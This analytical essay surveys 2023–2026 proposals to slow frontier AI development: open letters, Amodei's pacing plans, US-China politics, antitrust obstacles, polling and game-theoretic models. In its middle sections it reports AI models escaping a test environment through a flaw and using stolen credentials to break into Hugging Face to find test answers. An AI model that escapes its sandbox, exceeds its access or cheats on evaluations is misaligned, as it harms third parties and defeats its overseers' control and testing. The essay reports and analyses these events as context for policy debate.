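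A signature is better evidence of conviction when signing could harm the signer. An engineer who asks for slower progress may annoy an employer whose value depends on fast progress. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but they did not all run the same risk. Those at Anthropic were agreeing with the head of their company, Dario Amodei, who also signed.

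Signatures can also affect what people do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. People have common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. For example, a worried engineer may keep quiet while colleagues seem calm, then speak up after seeing that a thousand people have signed.

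### Four texts and what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute organised the first and third of these texts, and the Center for AI Safety organised the second.

| Text | Request | Some of the signatories | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | How to compare a new system's power with GPT-4's, and what to do if six months were not enough |
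| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | How large the risk is, and what anyone should do about it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | How much consensus and support would be enough, and who would judge |
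| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | Whether and when to slow down, and who would decide |

The extinction statement is a single sentence that proposes no action, so someone who wanted to stop building advanced AI could sign it alongside the head of a company that was building it. Amodei signed it but did not support the pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

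This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it applies less to legislation. Governments could have used six months to draft rules for testing and reporting whether or not the models of 2023 were worth studying.

The 2025 statement goes furthest, calling for a ban with no end date, but signatories can interpret its two conditions for lifting it very differently. A signatory who thought scientists would never agree that superintelligence is safe was asking for a permanent ban, while one who expected agreement within five years was asking for a delay. Earlier efforts to reach consensus on AI used different thresholds for agreement or none, so "broad scientific consensus" could be hard to recognise even if scientists reached it.

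*Pacing the Frontier* would restrict companies the least. It does not ask anyone to stop anything, which helps explain how staff from rival companies could all sign it.

### Distraction and self-interest

Both 2023 texts drew heavy criticism, much of it from researchers in AI ethics. Sætra and Danaher list five objections: that the risks are speculative, that the warnings distract from present harms, that they are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, that they would deprive people of AI's benefits, and that they add to the hype about AI.

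The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality, unreliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that a focus on existential threats makes other harms seem unreal or unimportant. He added that research money and attention are limited, so people have to choose their worries carefully.

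Sætra and Danaher reply that organisations routinely deal with very different risks at once. A chemical company has to prevent spills this month and also prepare for long-term changes that could end its business. But a legislature with time for one AI bill still has to choose what goes in it. Some measures would serve both camps, such as outside audits for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Sætra and Danaher doubt that every critic would accept a partnership between the camps. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms.

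The charge of self-interest has changed since 2023. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. In 2026 the companies' leaders were asking for regulation, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests they may just want rules that cement their position and keep out new competitors.

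A company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its letters. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, made this point in September. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had worked to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments have yet to require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. This doesn't answer Bores, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy, unlike a law.

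Even proof of a selfish motive would not show how large the danger is. Fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from fear of it.

### The July request

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models, one of them an unreleased research system, escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

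Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. That makes the incidents weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, but still evidence that developers can misjudge what a test environment will contain.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

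The text does not specify the tools. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Outsiders struggle to measure even one company's pace of research, as the dispute over METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic showed.

The signatories want different things from the request. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Schulman wants companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, if necessary. Gao may not want a complete halt either, but he is asking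 for a slowdown now, while the signatories Wildeford described want to prepare for one that might be needed.

In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures controlled who could use a model, and they would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the two models that broke in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Pacing AI development would have to cover work done before customers can use a model.

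### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a much more ambitious plan, described in Axios' *First look*, to put off superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all major powers, and companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

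Verification would depend on openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, says companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to run a copy. Outside groups could then check the companies' work, and others should be able to see if a laboratory began to automate its research faster than the deal allowed.

So much openness would also let lagging companies learn how the leaders build their models. The AI Futures Project can accept this because it wants to spread power across more companies and countries, and fears that a single company or government could otherwise control superintelligence. An official who wants the United States to keep its lead would see that shared knowledge as a reason to reject the plan. Kokotajlo expects the intended audience probably won't listen, but still thinks it good to recommend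 what would actually help.

### Resignations and warnings in September

In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and another of its models produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem. Between the two events, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

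Two days after that essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

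Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of the danger, but only Coxon left. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best. A worried researcher's decision to resign should depend partly on whether the company would be more careful if they stayed, which an estimate of extinction risk doesn't measure.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of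 hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

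The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They agreed on a direction but had not settled how much to slow down, who would check, or what would happen to a company that carried on. Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks many people in the industry believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. In his account, they therefore consider an indefinite pause impractical and hope at most to slow development enough to get the safeguards right.

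Martin also explains that a sincere executive might not act because no company wants to slow down without assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the executives spoke. Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

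### Washington and Beijing respond

The Trump administration's main answer was that China would not stop. On the day Coxon announced his departure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters." President Trump said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins." He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

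This is a good argument against a long American pause that China does not join. It is weaker against a treaty that would bind both countries, or against a delay much shorter than the American lead. Amodei accepts its main premise, that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, but disagrees about how much of its own lead the United States can give up for safety.

China's government did not say whether it would slow down. It called the executives' warnings "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the governance of AI and serve "no one's interests". Amodei's plan, which seeks China's cooperation on safety while keeping American controls on exports of advanced chips, helps explain the complaint. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder why they should help make AI development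 safer on terms that keep China behind the United States.

The two governments made a little progress. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows how limited the change was. With a hotline, one government can warn the other after something has gone wrong, but neither learns how fast the other's laboratories are moving. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

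In the United States, the Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. Congress was also slow to act, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead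 of regulating them.

People with opposite aims could welcome the accord because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests little more is needed. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

The executives' warnings also irritated some of the people they needed to persuade. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI company leaders as a serious political liability.

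### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is another obstacle. Competing companies are generally not allowed to agree to limit what they produce, because customers could pay more for less. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

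On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They argued that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers need to show more than similar statements, because four executives can each call for a slowdown without having agreed on anything. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid the detailed private talks that a joint slowdown would require. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

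A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals. It would also keep the most cautious company from falling behind. Executives who believe in a slowdown therefore have two practical reasons to ask for legislation, even if they also hope it will suit their business.

### Amodei's proposals in November

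Amodei published an outline of such a law on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first two resemble existing duties in California and the European Union, while the last two would be new.

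The speed limit is a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. He also thinks the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). This wait covers any model that "advances the frontier", but it restricts only research that would make future models more capable, so safety researchers could presumably use the new model immediately.

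Suppose the leading American company is eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and finishes a new model every six months. A 75-day wait can delay only the research that depends on the newest model. If all of the company's research depended on it, waiting 75 days for each of three generations of models would set the company back more than seven months, nearly its whole lead. Three 14-day waits would set it back six weeks. The real delay would be smaller in both cases because staff would keep working with the previous model. The delay grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks a wait is most necessary.

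Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that he means what he says, though it did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

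OpenAI's leaders called for restrictions at about the same time, arguing that laboratories should have to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude from such appeals in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that AI companies do not trust themselves or each other to control what they are building in an unregulated race.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, where an industry steers its regulator to serve its own interests. The largest companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. But other parts of the plan weaken the accusation. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. A company that wanted a friendly regulator would more likely ask for one national rule and protection from lawsuits.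 And if the compulsory wait, like Anthropic's own, applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would hold back the leaders while others caught up.

Some critics think the plan asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports protecting state laws and liability but finds Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example from the front of the race encourages others to race as well.

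The plan's prospects in Congress have improved. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

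### What the public thinks about the pace

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Only about a third of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey preferred slower progress. The public may be more cautious than researchers, but the questions differed and the surveys were three years apart.

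About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers give little evidence that long-term and present concerns compete. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the administration's main reason for not slowing down.

None of this shows support for a particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a two-week wait, a ten-year treaty or just fewer data centres nearby. Although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few people thought either party was better at dealing with it, so a politician can't be sure of winning votes by campaigning to slow AI.

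### Where the strategies part

| Strategy | Supporters | What it assumes about verification | What it assumes about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the option to slow down | The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | The tools do not exist yet, but an international effort can develop them in time | Companies and countries might slow down together if they could check on each other |
| Mandatory wait | Amodei | Evaluators inside a company can see how it uses a new model | The American lead, with export controls, is long enough to cover the delay |
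| Verified slowdown until 2040 | AI Futures Project | Companies can reveal nearly everything except model weights | China and the United States would both prefer a slower race |
| General pause | The 2023 pause letter; the 2025 statement, for superintelligence only | Outsiders can tell that training has stopped | All the main developers will stop, or governments will make them |
| Continued speed | Trump, Bessent and Sacks | Companies can police themselves, with some outside evaluation | China will not stop |

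The same person can support more than one of these strategies. Amodei signed the request for tools and also wants a mandatory wait, which Congress could impose before the international tools are ready. The main division is between supporters of a wait and supporters of a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

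His own head of alignment science, Hubinger, has put the last of these reasons in doubt. A few months of waiting help only if researchers know roughly what to do in that time, and Hubinger has said that nobody at Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. That does not mean a plan is impossible, and he has not called for a pause. But a less hopeful reader could accept everything he says about the current state of the research and conclude that the company should stop now.

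Supporters and opponents of a delay disagree mainly about China. If American companies are eight months ahead, a short delay carries little danger. If they are six weeks ahead, or if a Chinese company could leap forward by automating its own research, Bessent's argument applies to short delays too. Better estimates of the lead could narrow this dispute, but they would not persuade someone who thinks any risk of losing the race is too high.

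Supporters of a wait and supporters of a treaty differ on verification. An American law can require American companies to admit evaluators, and Anthropic has already admitted some. Nobody has an equivalent arrangement for Chinese laboratories. A wait of 60 to 90 days does not need one as long as the American lead lasts, but a slowdown until 2040 does, because over 14 years a rival that secretly kept up its speed would overtake everyone who complied.

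## Why agreement about a risk can leave strategy unsettled

Suppose two governments agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of whatever they value. Their expected loss is 50 units. Each has to decide whether to slow its own developers, which would lose it 8 units in delayed benefits. The governments also agree on what slowing would achieve. If their rivals then slow down too, the risk falls to 4 per cent, which cuts the expected loss by 10 units. If the rivals carry on, the risk falls only to 4.8 per cent, which cuts the loss by 2. Neither government expects the rivals to slow down first.

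Let p be the chance that the rivals join. The expected saving is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, which exceeds the cost of 8 only if p is above 75 per cent. Two governments that agree about the danger can therefore adopt opposite policies. One that puts p at 90 per cent expects to gain 1.2 units by slowing, while one that puts it at 50 per cent expects to lose 2.

They could also split because they value the outcomes differently:

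| Cost of slowing | Loss from a catastrophe | Chance of rivals joining at which slowing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | Above 75% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Above 25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | Any |
| 12 | 1,000 | None |
| 8 | 500 | None |
| 8 | 2,000 | Above 25% |
| 8 | 5,000 | Any |

Someone who counts everyone who might ever be born will consider extinction a far greater loss than someone who counts only people alive today. Someone waiting for a drug that AI might help discover will give more weight to the harm from delay. Researchers can't determine who is right by testing an AI model.

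The governments' shared estimate of 5 per cent doesn't affect the decision. Every result in the table would be the same if both had put the risk at 20 per cent and expected slowing to cut it by the same number of percentage points. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) made the related point that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. The Delphi study came closer than most surveys to measuring this change, because it asked about each risk with and without mitigations.

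### When the rival faces the same choice

The example treats the rivals' decision as a matter of chance, but rivals also weigh their own gains and losses. If one rival had already slowed and brought the shared risk down to 4.8 per cent, a government that slowed too would save another 8 units from the lower risk and lose 8 from slowing. It would do just as well to let the rival slow alone.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse two companies or countries each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to both parties. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

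When r is 3/4, starting is the better choice whatever the other party does. If the other party holds back, starting yields 1/4 instead of 0, and if the other party starts, starting yields −1/2 instead of −3/4. So both start and each loses 1/2, although both could have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When r is 3/2, starting leaves a party worse off even if the other party has already started, so neither should start.

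Two projects may not be twice as dangerous as one, however. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk, and each party gets 1 − r if both start. With r at 3/2, a party whose rival has started loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/2 by holding back. If the rival holds back, it should also hold back. The table applies Conitzer's formulas to both assumptions:

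| Expected damage (r) | If the damage adds up | If a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 each | Both start and gain 3/4 each |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 each | Both start and gain 1/4 each |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Each does what it expects the other to do |

Two governments can therefore agree that r is 3/2 and still disagree about how to respond to a rival that has started a project, because one thinks a second project would make disaster more likely and the other doesn't. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

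Conitzer compares the case in the bottom right of the table to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it all down. A tenant therefore gains nothing by leaving candles unlit if the other lights them anyway. But it would be strange for both to light them, since leaving them unlit is the natural default. Conitzer's best explanation is that the tenants had always lit tiny, harmless candles and still expect each other to light candles now that the shops sell only huge ones. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to keep developing AI because everyone always has.

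The two kinds of game need different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. Each tenant, however, only needs to be confident that the other will leave the candles unlit, because neither wants to burn the house down.

Conitzer's formulas include no extra penalty for being the only party without self-improving AI. American officials who opposed a slowdown in 2026 because China might pull ahead would add one. Suppose the damage adds up, r is 3/2, and being left behind adds a further loss of 1. A party whose rival has started then loses 2 by starting and 2.5 by holding back. The penalty means each party should start if it expects the other to, whereas without it neither should start, whatever the other does.

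The analysis also assumes that r is known, although Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risk well enough to estimate it. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and joined a working group listing the conditions under which starting would make sense. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including that security flaws in software be fixed, that people deeply understand how to align advanced AI, and that the AI not take over most of the universe with space probes.

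Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different scenarios in mind. Some pictured today's AI, but much better at hacking and mathematics. Others pictured AI that builds factories and robots, or AI whose thinking is so far beyond ours that consulting people would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help a lot in the first scenario and hardly at all in the last. The organisers therefore got little guidance from the group's shared alarm about what to do first.

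### When more research sharpens a dispute

Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that more research often widens such differences in politics, even when the research is good. Scientists who study a complex problem produce more facts than anyone can combine into one picture, so each side can find sound facts that support its values. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

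A scientist's discipline can also influence the choice. In 2001, two researchers reported that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A scientist who engineers crops called the work worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes move between plants agreed that some of the methods were poor but thought half of the paper was well supported.

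Sarewitz also expects uncertainty to grow as the political stakes rise, because more institutions and disciplines then examine each claim. For more than a decade, research for the US Department of Energy indicated that only 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store, which was little enough to meet the safety standards. Under pressure from critics, the department dug a tunnel and found water containing traces of nuclear weapons tests, which suggested that it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. The extra research made a decision harder, but it also showed that the department had been too confident in the earlier estimate.

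Patel and Narayanan likewise drew opposite conclusions from the same Anthropic figures on Claude's share of the company's research. But neither reading is obviously a value judgement, and the study of podcast arguments also traced few disputes about existential risk to values. Sarewitz would suspect that some technical arguments concealed differences in values. Even so, research could help answer questions such as whether a rival could secretly break an agreement to slow down.

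Sarewitz wants politicians to settle disputes over values openly before they ask scientists for help. He proposes, half-jokingly, a "quiet period" in which anyone who cites science in a public debate must also declare their values and interests. His model is the 2000 US presidential election. The official margin in Florida was 537 votes, but machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on what counted as a valid vote. Better counting could not have settled which standard to use, but the courts ended the dispute within 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the process.

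A country can settle a dispute over an AI law in much the same way, but there is no equivalent court for disputes between countries. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments are also losing the shared processes they once used to establish facts. It adds that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and that China can't accept inspections that expose confidential model weights and training methods.

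The best example of science helping to resolve an environmental dispute is the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sarewitz accepts that having a single main cause helped, but governments were ready to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. A substitute would help with AI too. If researchers found a way to build equally capable systems that people could reliably control, the cost of caution in the first example might fall from 8 units to 1. Each government would then act whatever it expected its rival to do.

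### Which claims about AI deserve trust

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes is known for arguing that the public should trust an established scientific consensus. In her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*, she argues that science is reliable because a community checks its members' claims, not because of any single method. *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?* (Kuykendall, 2022) lists some of her conditions, including that the community be diverse and transparent and take criticism seriously.

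Oreskes and Sarewitz disagree less than they seem to, because she accepts that a scientific consensus does not entail a consensus on policy. Two contributors to her book raised that point, citing the Trump administration, which they said accepted climate science but rejected measures to limit climate change. Even if AI researchers met all her conditions, governments would still have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for a smaller risk.

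Oreskes examined cases in which scientists were badly wrong, such as eugenics, and found that informed experts had usually objected at the time, so there was no real consensus. By this standard, AI researchers have no consensus on whether people will lose control of advanced AI. They are much closer to consensus on narrower claims, such as that AI can find unknown flaws in software and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

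The field also only partly meets the condition of diversity. The UN panel is international, but the big surveys reach few researchers in China, and people in AI ethics and AI safety rarely check each other's work. In Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical* (2019), Oreskes warns against "methodological fetishism", the insistence that only one kind of evidence counts. Her example is the claim that there is no good evidence for eating less meat. A double-blind trial of that is impossible because people know what they are eating. Critics who dismiss every argument about future AI until a system seizes power make a similar mistake, as do engineers who ignore any harm that an automated test can't score.

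Funding is a bigger problem. Oreskes points out that studies funded by tobacco companies were much less likely to find that tobacco caused disease. Kuykendall imagines tobacco company employees alone reaching a consensus that second-hand smoke is harmless, and argues that the consensus would be suspect however good the data looked. AI companies run most of the detailed tests of their own models, and outsiders can verify few of them.

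The comparison with tobacco is strongest when a company reports that its model is safe enough to sell. A company that admits its agents broke into another firm's systems is usually speaking against its own interest, which makes the admission more credible. Some critics think such admissions are advertising because they make the product sound powerful. Conitzer doubts that any company would market a product by how much damage it can do.

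### Two opposite lessons from expert division

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the lack of expert consensus on AI risk as a warning in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that virtually every scientist who worked on the first atomic bombs would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. By contrast, of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares take a split like this as a sign of an immature field.

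Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scientific field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear weapon, because designing one required understanding in detail how it worked. But AI companies can train models without knowing how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who "grow" bigger and bigger bombs while still arguing about why they explode.

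The field's immaturity is a good reason not to treat disagreement as proof of safety. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, because a field too immature to show that AI is safe may also be too immature to show that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this when they write that disagreement alone doesn't establish their thesis. Some of the disagreement is about society rather than machines. Many sceptics expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, and a complete theory of neural networks would not show whether they are right.

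Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody has a theory that could predict an AI catastrophe, but they conclude that governments should ignore estimates of its probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable records or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider their numbers guesses.

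Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't make such guesses trustworthy. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same answers but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that reliably telling which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing from their record.

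Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this objection by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom.

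That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else would ask the companies to prove their case. A government also still has to decide, even if it refuses to name a probability. In the first example, slowing down is worthwhile if it is expected to cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. A government that accepts the example's assumptions and doesn't slow down is betting that the reduction would be smaller than that.

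### Measures that suit several views

If neither side can show that it is right, governments can look for policies that both would accept. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a legal scholar's term for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. For example, a campaigner against biased hiring software and a researcher who fears extinction can both want employees to be able to report what their company is hiding.

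In the first example, such a measure might cost 1 unit and cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points even if no rival copied it. This would reduce the expected loss from 50 units to 48, so both governments should adopt it. But they would still face that loss of 48 units and disagree about slowing down.

A measure can also have everyone's support and still not be carried out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, yet the US federal government had taken no concrete action on them. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which requires action from many people. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and hospitals and power companies have to repair their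 systems. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies, which makes restrictions tempting even when they work less well.

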